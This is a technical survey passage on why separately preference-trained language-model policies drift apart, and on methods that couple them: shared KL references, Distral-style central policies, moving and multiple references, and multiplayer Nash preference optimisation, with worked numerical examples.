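# Keeping several fine-tuned policies from drifting apart during preference optimisation

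## Why policies trained on preferences drift apart

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a large language model, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions. People compare pairs of the model's responses and mark the one they like better, and training then makes responses of the preferred kind more probable. Researchers call the model at this stage a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so this probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens.

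Most of the literature deals with a single policy, but a laboratory or several cooperating parties may train several at once, each with its own preference data, objective or group of users. The policies often start as copies of the same model and then drift apart, unless some coupling makes the training of one depend on another. Work on such couplings has no settled name and appears in multi-task reinforcement learning, federated learning (where participants train together without sharing their data), game theory and research on merging models.

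### Reasons for several policies, and for keeping them close

The simplest reason to train more than one policy is that people disagree. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate model responses to prompts about gender. In 85.3% of cases, raters gave the same response different scores. A policy trained on everyone's judgements tends to follow the larger group. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute this weakness to the assumption that all annotators want the same thing. Separate models for different groups already exist. OpinionGPT, one of the systems compared in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), consists of eleven adapters (small sets of extra weights on a common model), each fine-tuned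 on text from a single social group. That training did not use preference pairs.

There are other reasons to train several policies. Hospitals or companies may be unable to pool their users' comparisons, so each trains its own copy. Several policies searching for solutions to the same problem may try more approaches than one would. Conflicting answers from separately trained policies are a rough sign of uncertainty. And a team of software agents may need a planner and a critic with different habits.

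Despite these arguments for difference, there are reasons to limit it. One policy's answers make good training examples for another only if the other could plausibly have produced similar ones. Averaging the weights of two models tends to work when the models have stayed close to each other, but can fail badly otherwise. A company with a version for each of its markets will also want the versions to agree on facts and on which requests to refuse. The policies don't have to be identical, and how close they should be depends on which of these benefits the trainer wants.

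### From comparisons to a policy

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, y_w (the preferred one) and y_l (the rejected one). To turn such pairs into numbers, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

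If 60% of people prefer A to B, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, fits a reward model to the pairs and then looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping them changes its value. The temperature β sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring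 answers.

This objective has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Fix a prompt, add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and therefore

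π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially in its reward. Because β divides the reward inside the exponent, a small β turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and nobody can compute it for a language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, avoids the problem by solving the equation for the reward: r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy and the reference:

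L = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ),

averaged over the pairs. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO needs no reward model and can run on a stored file of comparisons. With ample data its optimum is the same as before. With thin data the KL penalty can lose its hold: if a pair carries a single label, the observed preference is 100%, and the loss keeps falling however far the policy pushes the two responses apart.

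Much of the work on sharing between policies uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. During training, the policy samples a group of responses, called rollouts, to each question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*). A scorer gives each response a reward, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In a group of four with one correct answer, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 become about 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. The update makes the tokens of above-average responses more probable and those of below-average responses less probable. It also clips the incentive for large changes and includes a KL penalty to the reference, with β = 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Because the group supplies the baseline, GRPO needs no second network to estimate expected reward, which reduces memory use, an advantage noted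 in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* scored answers with a learned reward model. Many later experiments instead use a verifier, a program that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. Some, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), also omit the KL penalty. People seldom dispute whether an answer is correct, so results obtained with a verifier need not hold for matters of taste.

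### How a mild disagreement becomes a large one

Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. A is preferred by 60% of users in one group and 40% in another, and each group trains its own policy from this reference. The reward gap is 0.405 in both groups, favouring A in the first and B in the second, so under the exact solution each policy's odds of giving its group's favoured answer are 1.5^(1/β).

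At β = 1 the odds are 1.5, and the policies give A probabilities of 60% and 40%, matching the groups. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5^10, or about 57.7, and the policies give A probabilities of about 98.3% and 1.7%. The gap between the policies is then almost 97 percentage points, compared with 20 between the groups.

With two answers and a 50/50 reference, the KL divergence can't exceed ln 2 = 0.693, which is its value when a policy always answers A. At β = 0.1, the penalty for that policy is only 0.069, while its average reward rises by 0.203, half the reward gap of 0.405 between the answers. At β = 1, the penalty is 0.693, which exceeds the gain in reward.

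A β of 0.1 is within the typical range of 0.01 to 0.1 given in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The paper proves that, with two possible outcomes, if a share p of the population prefers an answer, the best policy gives that answer a probability proportional to π_ref · p^(1/β). In its example, an 80/20 split in preferences becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001% at β = 0.1. The paper considers one policy for a mixed population, where the minority's answer almost disappears. If two policies are trained on populations whose majorities prefer opposite answers, the same effect pushes the policies apart.

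Researchers disagree about which part of the objective is responsible. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL term. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames reward maximisation itself and treats the KL term as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. The formula supports this second account on the direction of the effect, since a larger β brings both policies back towards the reference. But Slocum and colleagues also make a narrower objection, which is correct, that a single β controls both how sharply the policy concentrates on its most likely answers and how strongly it follows the reference, so reducing one increases the other.

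So why not simply raise β? Because the policy then learns less. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that GRPO with a larger KL coefficient of 0.04 took longer to collapse but ended well below the accuracy of the paper's own method. (That 0.04 is not comparable with a β of 0.04 in DPO. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, and β means something only in relation to the size of the rewards.)

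Real preference data produce smaller differences between policies than the two-answer example. Ali and colleagues trained separate DPO models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They did this with seven model architectures of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Models trained on liberal ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservative ratings, and the gap between White and Black ratings was 0.046. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. By comparison, DPO on the full set of toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to the original model, about seven times the difference between the sexes.

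Several things could explain why these gaps are modest. Raters within each group disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when everyone agrees, was between 0.33 and 0.44. An average over many prompts can also hide opposite choices on individual ones, and finite training may stop far short of the optimum that the formula describes. The experiment shows that different groups' preferences lead to different behaviour, but not how far apart the underlying distributions were.

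Policies can drift apart even when the people supplying the preferences agree, because if many responses are equally correct, many different policies earn the same reward and training can end at any of them. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that methods which learn from the policy's own samples reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model than methods which learn from fixed data. SimPO, a relative of DPO that also trains on pairs of good and bad answers, behaved like the other fixed-data methods. The paper also proves that, under idealised conditions and with a reward of 0 or 1, training on the policy's own samples converges to the fully successful policy closest to the starting model. Two copies trained this way on the same task should therefore end at the same policy. Copies trained on separate sets of stored preference pairs have no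 such guarantee and would probably drift further apart, though the paper compared each model only with its own starting point.

### Drift from the reference and drift apart

The KL penalty in all these methods limits how far each policy drifts from its reference, but it has no term for how far the policies drift from one another. In the example above, at β = 0.1, each policy has a KL divergence of 0.607 from the reference. If both groups had preferred A by 60%, each divergence would still have been 0.607, but the distance between the policies would have been zero.

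Dividing one group's exact solution by the other's makes the point in general. The common reference cancels, which leaves

log(π₁(y)/π₂(y)) = (r₁(y) − r₂(y))/β + a constant.

How much the two policies disagree in ranking any two responses depends on the difference between the two groups' rewards, divided by β. A better reference policy would not remove that disagreement.

There are four common ways to measure the distance between policies. One is the KL divergence. To estimate it for two policies, one samples responses from π₁ and averages log π₁ − log π₂, as for a policy and its reference. It has no upper limit, and its value depends on its direction. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the direction used in the training objective penalises responses that are improbable under the reference, but not the loss of responses that the reference would have given. A policy that always answers A and another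 that always answers B are therefore each only 0.693 from a 50/50 reference, while the KL divergence between them is infinite. KL also adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.01 per token over 500 tokens is 5 for the whole response. A reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two policies give to each response. It equals the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of responses. It is symmetric and runs from 0 to 1, which makes it easy to interpret, but it is infeasible to sum over all possible texts. A policy's high success rate is no evidence that its distribution is close to the target. In a small experiment, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used models simple enough to calculate both total variation and KL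 divergence. At β = 0.02, the trained policies produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time, yet their mean total variation from the target distribution was 0.70 and the mean KL divergence from the target to the policy was 5.86.

One can also sample answers from one policy, π₂, and compute the average log-probability that another policy, π₁, gives them. This requires only text from π₂, so it works when π₂'s probabilities or weights are unavailable. However, the result equals −KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) minus the entropy of π₂, so π₂ looks more distant than it is when its answers are very varied.

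Weight distance compares two models' parameters directly, so the models must have the same architecture. It takes little compute and helps indicate whether the models can be averaged, but it predicts behaviour poorly. Shenfeld and colleagues tested which kind of change best predicts forgetting, the loss of older skills during fine-tuning. In a toy task with images of handwritten digits, KL divergence from the starting model accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting when measured in one direction and 93% in the other. Total variation accounted for 80%, and three measures of weight change for between 34% and 58%. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its language models, and in some cases a larger KL divergence did not bring more forgetting. Both studies compare a policy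 with its own earlier state, so they apply to pairs of policies only by analogy, but they are a reason not to infer similar behaviour from similar weights.

For the two policies of the example the measures come out as follows, with natural logarithms throughout:

| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A under the two policies | 60% and 40% | 98.3% and 1.7% |
| KL divergence of each policy from the reference | 0.020 | 0.607 |
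| KL divergence between the policies | 0.081 | 3.92 |
| Total variation between the policies | 0.200 | 0.966 |
| Average log-probability of the peer's answers | −0.754 | −4.00 |

### What a common reference guarantees

A common reference does limit drift apart to some extent, and two standard inequalities show how much. Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a limit on total variation (TV): TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p ‖ q)/2). The triangle inequality adds that the distance between two policies cannot exceed the length of a detour through the reference. Together they give

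TV(π₁, π₂) ≤ √(KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref)/2) + √(KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref)/2).

At β = 1 each policy has a KL divergence of 0.0201 from the reference, so each root is 0.1003 and the bound is 0.2007. The actual distance is 0.2. The bound is tight here because the policies lie on opposite sides of the reference, so going through the reference adds no distance.

At β = 0.1 each root is 0.551 and the bound is 1.10. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. In this example, that happens for any β below about 0.14, which includes the whole range that Slocum and colleagues call typical. More generally, when two policies have the same KL divergence from their reference, the bound is informative only if that divergence is below 0.5. For a 500-token response, that is an average of 0.001 per token, which ordinary preference training could easily exceed.

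The argument also holds only if all the policies keep the same reference. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative form of GRPO that replaces the reference with the current policy at the start of each round. For a single policy, this only allows further movement. If several policies did this independently, each would have its own reference from the second round on, and the bound would need an extra term for the distance between the references.

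## Holding every policy near a common central policy

Policies with separate references can drift apart round after round. One remedy is to give them all the same reference and rebuild it from the policies as they train. The idea predates preference training of language models. *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) proposed it for agents that learn several video-game tasks at once. Training a single network on all the tasks was common, but updates for one task often interfered with those for another, and a task with large rewards could dominate the rest. Distral ("distill and transfer learning") trains a policy for each task alongside a central policy, and uses a KL penalty to keep each task policy near the central one. The reward is the game score, so the method involves no human preferences.

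### The objective and its two updates

At step t the agent is in a state s_t and takes an action a_t. (For a language model, the state would be the text so far and the action the next token.) With π₀ as the central policy and π₁ to π_n as the task policies, Distral maximises the sum over all tasks i of

E_{π_i} Σ_t γ^t [ R_i(a_t, s_t) − c_KL log(π_i(a_t|s_t)/π₀(a_t|s_t)) − c_Ent log π_i(a_t|s_t) ].

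R_i is the reward in task i, and γ, a number slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later steps. The second term, with weight c_KL, penalises KL divergence from the central policy π₀. The third term, with weight c_Ent, rewards entropy, meaning variety in the policy's actions. The objective links the task policies only through π₀, which appears in every task's penalty and changes during training.

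The simplest version alternates between two updates. The first holds the centre fixed, which leaves a separate problem for each task. If an episode lasts only one step, the solution has nearly the same form as the one for preference training:

π_i(a) ∝ π₀(a)^α · exp(R_i(a)/β), where β = c_KL + c_Ent and α = c_KL/β.

(Teh and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.) In longer episodes, an estimate of the total discounted future reward replaces R_i.

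The second update holds the task policies fixed and changes the central policy, π₀. Only the KL term contains π₀, and maximising that term means making the task policies' actions as probable as possible under π₀. This is distillation, which is ordinary training on rollouts from every task. Earlier distillation methods stopped there, whereas Distral uses the new central policy as the reference for the next update of the task policies.

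The entropy term prevents a collapse. With a single task and c_Ent = 0, the centre matches the policy, so the penalty falls to zero and the policy ends up always taking the action with the highest estimated reward. With several tasks, the agent may solve an easy one first. The centre and all the other policies can then converge on that solution and explore too little to find any reward in the harder tasks.

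### Two kinds of average

The direction of the KL divergence determines what kind of average the centre is. Distral minimises the sum of KL(π_i ‖ c) over the policies, where c is the centre. Writing m for the arithmetic mean of the n policies gives

Σ_i KL(π_i ‖ c) = a constant − n Σ_y m(y) log c(y).

Samples from m have their highest average log-probability under m itself, so the best centre is c = m. In Distral, this applies separately in each state, and policies that visit a state more often get more weight there.

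Reversing the direction gives

Σ_i KL(c ‖ π_i) = n Σ_y c(y) [ log c(y) − (1/n) Σ_i log π_i(y) ] = n · KL(c ‖ g) + a constant,

where g is the geometric mean: the product of the policies' probabilities, each raised to the power 1/n, rescaled to sum to one. The minimum is now at c = g.

If one policy gives a response a probability of 50% and another gives it 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 25% and the geometric mean is 2.2% before rescaling. An arithmetic centre therefore keeps responses that any one policy produces often, while a geometric centre favours responses that are reasonably probable under all of them.

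The arithmetic and geometric centres also differ in how strongly they hold the policies together. The arithmetic mean of n policies gives every response at least 1/n of the probability that any one policy gives it, so no policy's KL divergence from that mean can exceed ln n. For two policies the limit is 0.693, even if they never give the same answer, so with a small β the penalty for complete disagreement is small. The divergence from a geometric centre has no upper limit.

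To train an arithmetic centre, one can pick a policy at random, sample a response from it and train the centre on that response. A geometric centre needs the log-probabilities of all the policies. It is easy to use as the reference in DPO because its rescaling constant cancels, just as the partition function Z does.

### Distral in games

Teh and colleagues first tested Distral on a grid of two rooms joined by a corridor, in which each task had a different goal. The agent lost 0.1 points per time step and 0.5 for hitting a wall, and gained 1 for reaching the goal. Distral learned faster than agents that trained separately. Its central policy had learned to keep moving in the same direction in the corridor, which helps with every goal.

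The larger experiments used DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person, three-dimensional environments. The tasks were eight mazes, four navigation and memory tasks, and eight games of laser tag against computer-controlled opponents. Teh and colleagues compared four versions of Distral with three baselines, all of which used A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm of the time. One baseline trained a separate policy for each task, and another trained one policy on all tasks. The third combined the output of each task's own network with that of a network shared by all tasks, without any KL penalty. Two of the Distral versions also had this two-network design, which resembles a shared language model with an adapter for each group. Each of the seven algorithms had 36 runs (four for each of nine settings), with at least 400 million environment steps per task.

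In the mazes, all four versions of Distral learned faster than the baselines and reached higher final scores, and a larger share of their 36 runs went well. Versions without the entropy term learned faster at first but ended lower, as expected from the argument about exploration. In the navigation tasks, the two-network versions of Distral did best. In the laser-tag games, which differed most from one another, separate training was the strongest baseline, and Distral was not significantly better. The baseline with a common network but no KL penalty is the most informative comparison, because it shares parameters in the same way as two of the Distral versions. It was unstable in the mazes, which suggests that the penalty, not the shared parameters, made Distral more stable.

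Grid-world experiments only partly support the expectation that a centre helps most when tasks have much in common. *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (Le and Ta, 2023) compared separate training with two ways of sharing, Distral and a new method. Both ways of sharing helped a great deal when every agent had to pass through the same long corridor. All three methods did about equally well in a maze where the goals required conflicting behaviour. But sharing also helped on a map designed to leave the agents little in common, perhaps because they all still had to learn to avoid walls. The new method has no central policy, since a centre would need its own rollouts and have no use after training. Instead, each agent receives an extra reward for visiting states and taking actions similar to those of a randomly chosen peer.

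None of these experiments involved language. Distral's central policy changes during training and is formed from several policies. In language-model training, these two features appear separately, with some methods updating the reference during training and others building it from several models.

### The example over many rounds

A shared centre matters most when training runs for many rounds. In the earlier example, 60% of users in one group and 40% in the other prefer answer A, and both policies start at 50/50. If each round starts from a new reference and reaches the exact solution for it, the round adds the reward gap divided by β to the reference's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's.

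If each policy uses its own previous version as the reference, the first policy's log-odds rise by 0.405/β in every round and the second policy's fall by the same amount. After ten rounds at β = 1 they are 4.05 and −4.05, the same as after one round at β = 0.1. A large β therefore does little to keep the policies from drifting apart if the trainer often resets the reference.

With a shared centre, the gap between the policies stays constant after the first round. That round leaves the policies at 60% and 40%, and either kind of mean puts the centre back at 50%, so every later round repeats the first.

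Now suppose 60% of the first group and 45% of the second prefer A, so the reward gaps are 0.405 and −0.201. Both policies add their gaps to the same reference, so they differ by 0.606/β in log-odds whichever kind of centre they share. But the gaps no longer cancel. At β = 1, each round moves a geometric centre towards A by the average gap, 0.102 in log-odds, and both policies move with it. By the third round the second policy gives A a probability slightly above 50%, although 55% of its users prefer B. After fifty rounds the two policies give A probabilities of 99.6% and 99.2%. They are still close to each other, but the second policy rarely gives the answer most of its users prefer.

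The table shows the probabilities of A under the two policies after ten rounds at β = 1. After one round, the probabilities equal the groups' own shares in every row.

| Reference in each round | Groups at 60% and 40% | Groups at 60% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen original | 60% and 40% | 60% and 45% |
| Each policy's own last version | 98.3% and 1.7% | 98.3% and 11.9% |
| Shared geometric centre | 60% and 40% | 79.0% and 67.3% |
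| Shared arithmetic centre | 60% and 40% | 77.4% and 65.2% |
| Half geometric centre, half frozen original | 60% and 40% | 62.4% and 47.5% |

At β = 1 the arithmetic centre drifts only a little more slowly than the geometric one. At β = 0.1 the geometric centre keeps moving towards A, while the arithmetic centre settles at about 57%, with the policies at 98.7% and 15.1%. The second group then keeps its preferred answer, but the policies are far apart.

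The last row of the table suggests that dividing the penalty between the shared centre and the frozen original can limit both kinds of drift. The policies still differ by 0.606 in log-odds, and their shared movement towards A stops almost at once. Distral's entropy term has a similar effect, because it pulls every policy towards the uniform distribution. For language models, a frozen instruction-following model is probably a better target, because a uniform distribution over text would produce gibberish.

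### Moving references for a single policy

A frozen reference common to all the policies keeps the gap between them from growing round after round, but it can also prevent useful changes. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that standard methods keep a policy close to its starting model and also limit how far each update can go from the current policy. As training proceeds, fewer and fewer policies satisfy both conditions. Their method, DAR, combines the two conditions in one penalty:

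β [ α KL(π ‖ π_start) + (1 − α) KL(π ‖ π_now) ].

They prove that this is equivalent to a single KL penalty towards a weighted geometric mean of the starting model and the current policy. The proof uses the same identity as the derivation of the geometric centre.

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on judgements from a larger language model. Averaged over a summarisation task and two dialogue tasks, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's 92.4% of the time, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. Most of the advantage came from summarisation (98.3% compared with 83.0%) and little from harmless dialogue (85.8% compared with 85.5%). With α = 0, which removes the starting model from the penalty, responses became needlessly long and 8% of them never reached an end marker.

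DAR trains one policy, so its effect on several has to be inferred. If we ignore the method's rescaling of rewards and start from a 50/50 model, repeatedly applying the exact solution takes a policy's log-odds to the reward gap divided by αβ. If each policy in a set used DAR on its own, the gap between their log-odds would therefore stop growing at 1/α times its first-round size. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, the groups at 60% and 40% would again end at 98.3% and 1.7%. Replacing π_now with a centre common to all the policies would avoid this growth, as in the last row of the table.

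Another kind of moving reference follows the policy at a distance. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, which they update by the rule

θ_average ← η θ_average + (1 − η) θ,

and they recommend η = 0.99 with an update every ten training steps. They trained on questions whose answers a program can check. For a model of 3 billion parameters that learned to use a search engine, replacing GRPO's fixed reference with the moving average raised mean accuracy on seven question sets from 31.2% to 34.8%. A more accurate estimate of the KL divergence accounted for a further rise to about 42%. In mathematics, a model of 1.5 billion parameters improved from 50.8% to 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

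Zhang and Ba also work out when such training is stable. If the reward keeps pushing the policy in the same direction, the distance between the policy and its moving average settles at a constant value while both continue to move. The average limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it moves in total. If several policies each had their own moving average, this would probably only delay their drift apart. 100 updates at η = 0.99 would separate them as much as one full round with their own last versions as references, if averaging weights acted like averaging log-probabilities, which is at best roughly true for small changes.

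### Several references for one policy

A reference can also combine several frozen models. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, train one policy with a weighted sum of KL penalties, one for each reference. Their aim is to transfer knowledge from other models, not to keep policies together. They considered an exact solution too difficult and instead solved a simpler objective that is never larger than the original. The result is ordinary DPO with a "virtual" reference, the weighted harmonic mean of the models' probabilities:

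π_virtual(y) = 1 / Σ_k (α_k / π_k(y)).

*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) summarises an exact solution derived by Aminian and colleagues, in which the combined reference is the weighted geometric mean of the reference models. The choice between the geometric and harmonic means matters when the models disagree. If two references give a response probabilities of 50% and 0.1%, the harmonic mean with equal weights is 0.2% and the geometric mean is 2.2%. Under the harmonic mean, a low probability from either reference is therefore nearly enough to rule the response out.

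Models from different families can assign very different log-probabilities to the same text, which made training unstable. Le and colleagues therefore clip the additional references' log-probabilities to a narrow range around those of the model the policy starts from. They also give more weight to references that distinguish more sharply between the two responses in a pair, regardless of whether they favour the right one.

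Le and colleagues mainly measure how often the method ranks the preferred response first in preference pairs held out from training. On three small datasets, where many of the rankings came from models such as GPT-4, a Llama policy with Mistral as its second reference scored 97.2%, 97.0% and 61.3%, compared with 93.9%, 94.4% and 54.8% for DPO. When the two models swapped roles, the gains were between 0.3 and 3.8 points. On three larger datasets, the Llama policy gained 3 to 5 points and the Mistral policy about 1 point or less. The method needed clipping to beat DPO on the hardest small dataset, where its accuracy without clipping was 45%, compared with DPO's 54%.

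This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Le and colleagues rank the two responses by the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, and their virtual reference already contains information from the second model. The gains are smaller in their test on general benchmarks, which avoids this problem. With three references, the average score rose from 65.0 to 66.1 for Mistral, from 51.4 to 52.4 for Llama and from 54.0 to 55.3 for Qwen.

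Wu and Echarghaoui tested the approach on a Qwen policy with 0.5 billion parameters, using seven references with 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets, UltraFeedback and SafeRLHF, and measured accuracy by how often the trained policy gave the preferred response a higher probability per token. The original weights depend on the same pairs as the loss, which Wu and Echarghaoui suspected caused overfitting, so they devised four alternatives. Two set the weights in advance from separate validation data, one by each reference's accuracy and the other by how sharply it distinguishes responses. The third sets them from the previous batch of training pairs. The fourth picks a single reference for each batch and learns which choices tend to improve accuracy.

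All four did better than the original weights on SafeRLHF, but plain DPO with one reference usually did better still. On SafeRLHF, single-reference DPO outperformed every combination of references for six of the seven possible reference models. On UltraFeedback, the one exception was a weighted sum of separate DPO losses with weights based on accuracy, and its lead was small relative to the error bars. The weights based on sharpness did badly because they gave most of the weight to the most confident reference, Phi-3, which was also wrong most often.

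This is evidence against using several references by default, but it isn't conclusive. The study covers one small policy, a single pass through the data and three to five random samples of each dataset. The original method broke down numerically on UltraFeedback, and the loss that Wu and Echarghaoui give for it lacks the clipping that Le and colleagues found essential for models from different families. The seven references also mostly performed similarly, so there was little to gain from combining them. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that a reference mainly keeps the text coherent and that the policy learns nearly everything from the preference pairs.

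If policies train at the same time and share the same frozen references with the same weights, those references should have the same effect as one frozen reference, because the combined reference cancels in the same way.

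## Policies that use one another as opponents

Distral's task policies influence one another through the KL penalty, but policies can also affect one another's rewards. Preference data consist of comparisons, so a trainer can score a policy by how often its answers beat those of another policy, its opponent. The trainer then doesn't need to assign each response its own reward, which matters because some preferences can't be represented by such rewards.

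### Preferences that run in a circle

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes a population that chooses among three answers, A, B and C. One group prefers B to A, another prefers A to C, and a third prefers C to B. Each group has no preference within the other two pairs. If these groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, and people with no preference choose at random, B beats A in 65% of comparisons, A beats C in 67.5% and C beats B in 67.5%. To fit these results, the Bradley-Terry model would have to give B a higher reward than A, A a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than B, which is impossible.

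A reward model trained on these comparisons would put A slightly ahead, because the people who prefer B to A are the smallest group. Munos and colleagues point out that a policy that maximises this reward always answers A, and would switch to always answering B if that group became slightly larger than the others. A KL penalty softens this effect, and a larger β softens it more. With a uniform reference policy, the exact solution gives A a probability of about 45% at β = 0.1 and 96% at β = 0.01.

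They propose aiming for a Nash equilibrium instead, a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The players here are two policies, and the equilibrium policy is

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a random person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. The players' roles are interchangeable, so π* wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. In the example, π* gives A and B probabilities of 35% each and C 30%. Against it, A wins 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.675 = 0.5 of the time, and B and C also win exactly half. A small change in the population changes these probabilities only slightly.

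To find such a policy, Munos and colleagues use a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. The policy writes one response, an opponent writes the other, and the estimate becomes the policy's reward. A KL penalty still holds the policy near the initial model. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, writes the resulting equilibrium as

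π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β).

This is the exact solution from ordinary preference training, with the reward replaced by the win rate against the policy itself. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so β is on a different scale. If A and B are the only answers and 60% of people prefer A, A's win rate is 0.1 higher than B's against any opponent, whereas the Bradley-Terry reward gap is 0.405. With β = 0.1 and a 50/50 reference, the policy gives A a probability of 73%, whereas training on the Bradley-Terry reward would give it 98%.

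Nash-MD, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, trains a policy against a geometric mixture of that policy and the initial one. They prove that the policy itself converges to the regularised equilibrium, at least when the algorithm can set each response's probability separately. A variant, Nash-EMA, uses a moving average of the policy's past weights as the opponent. Both algorithms train only one policy, so there are no peers that could drift apart.

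### An update for several policies

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, extend the game to n policies. For their theoretical analysis, they assume that in each round policy i maximises

(1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} P(π ≻ π_j) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ g_i),

where g_i is the geometric mean of the other policies. The learning rate η takes the place of 1/β. Penalising divergence from g_i has the same effect as averaging separate penalties towards each opponent, by the identity that gave the geometric centre.

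If w_i(y) is the average rate at which response y beats the opponents, the problem has the familiar form of a reward minus a KL penalty, with w_i as the reward and g_i as the reference. Its exact solution is the update

π_i^new(y) ∝ [ Π_{j≠i} π_j(y) ]^{1/(n−1)} · exp(η w_i(y)).

The factor in square brackets pulls the policies together, because each starts the round from the others' average. The exponential factor raises the probability of answers that win.

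With two answers and the same judge for every policy, the exponential factor adds the same amount to every policy's log-odds. The gap between any two policies then depends only on the geometric means, and with n policies each round multiplies it by −1/(n − 1). Suppose three policies have log-odds of 2, 0 and −2, giving answer A probabilities of 88%, 50% and 12%. Apart from the common shift, one round takes the log-odds to −1, 0 and 1, and the next to 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The sign flips because each policy's starting point leaves out its own probabilities. With only two policies, the gap would change sign every round without shrinking. Vojnović notes that giving a policy some weight in its own average removes this kind of oscillation.

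With more answers, the win rates can differ between policies because they face different opponents. A bound that Vojnović derives implies that three policies with a common judge still converge on one another if η is below 2.

Using different judges leaves a lasting but limited gap between the policies. If the three judges prefer A to B 60%, 50% and 40% of the time and η = 10, the policies settle at choosing A about 66%, 50% and 34% of the time. If each policy instead started every round from its own last version, the first and third would move one unit of log-odds further from 50% each round.

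### Opponents that write no answers

As in DPO, comparing two responses removes the update's normalising constant. Wu and colleagues define

h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} log(π_j(y)/π_j(y′)).

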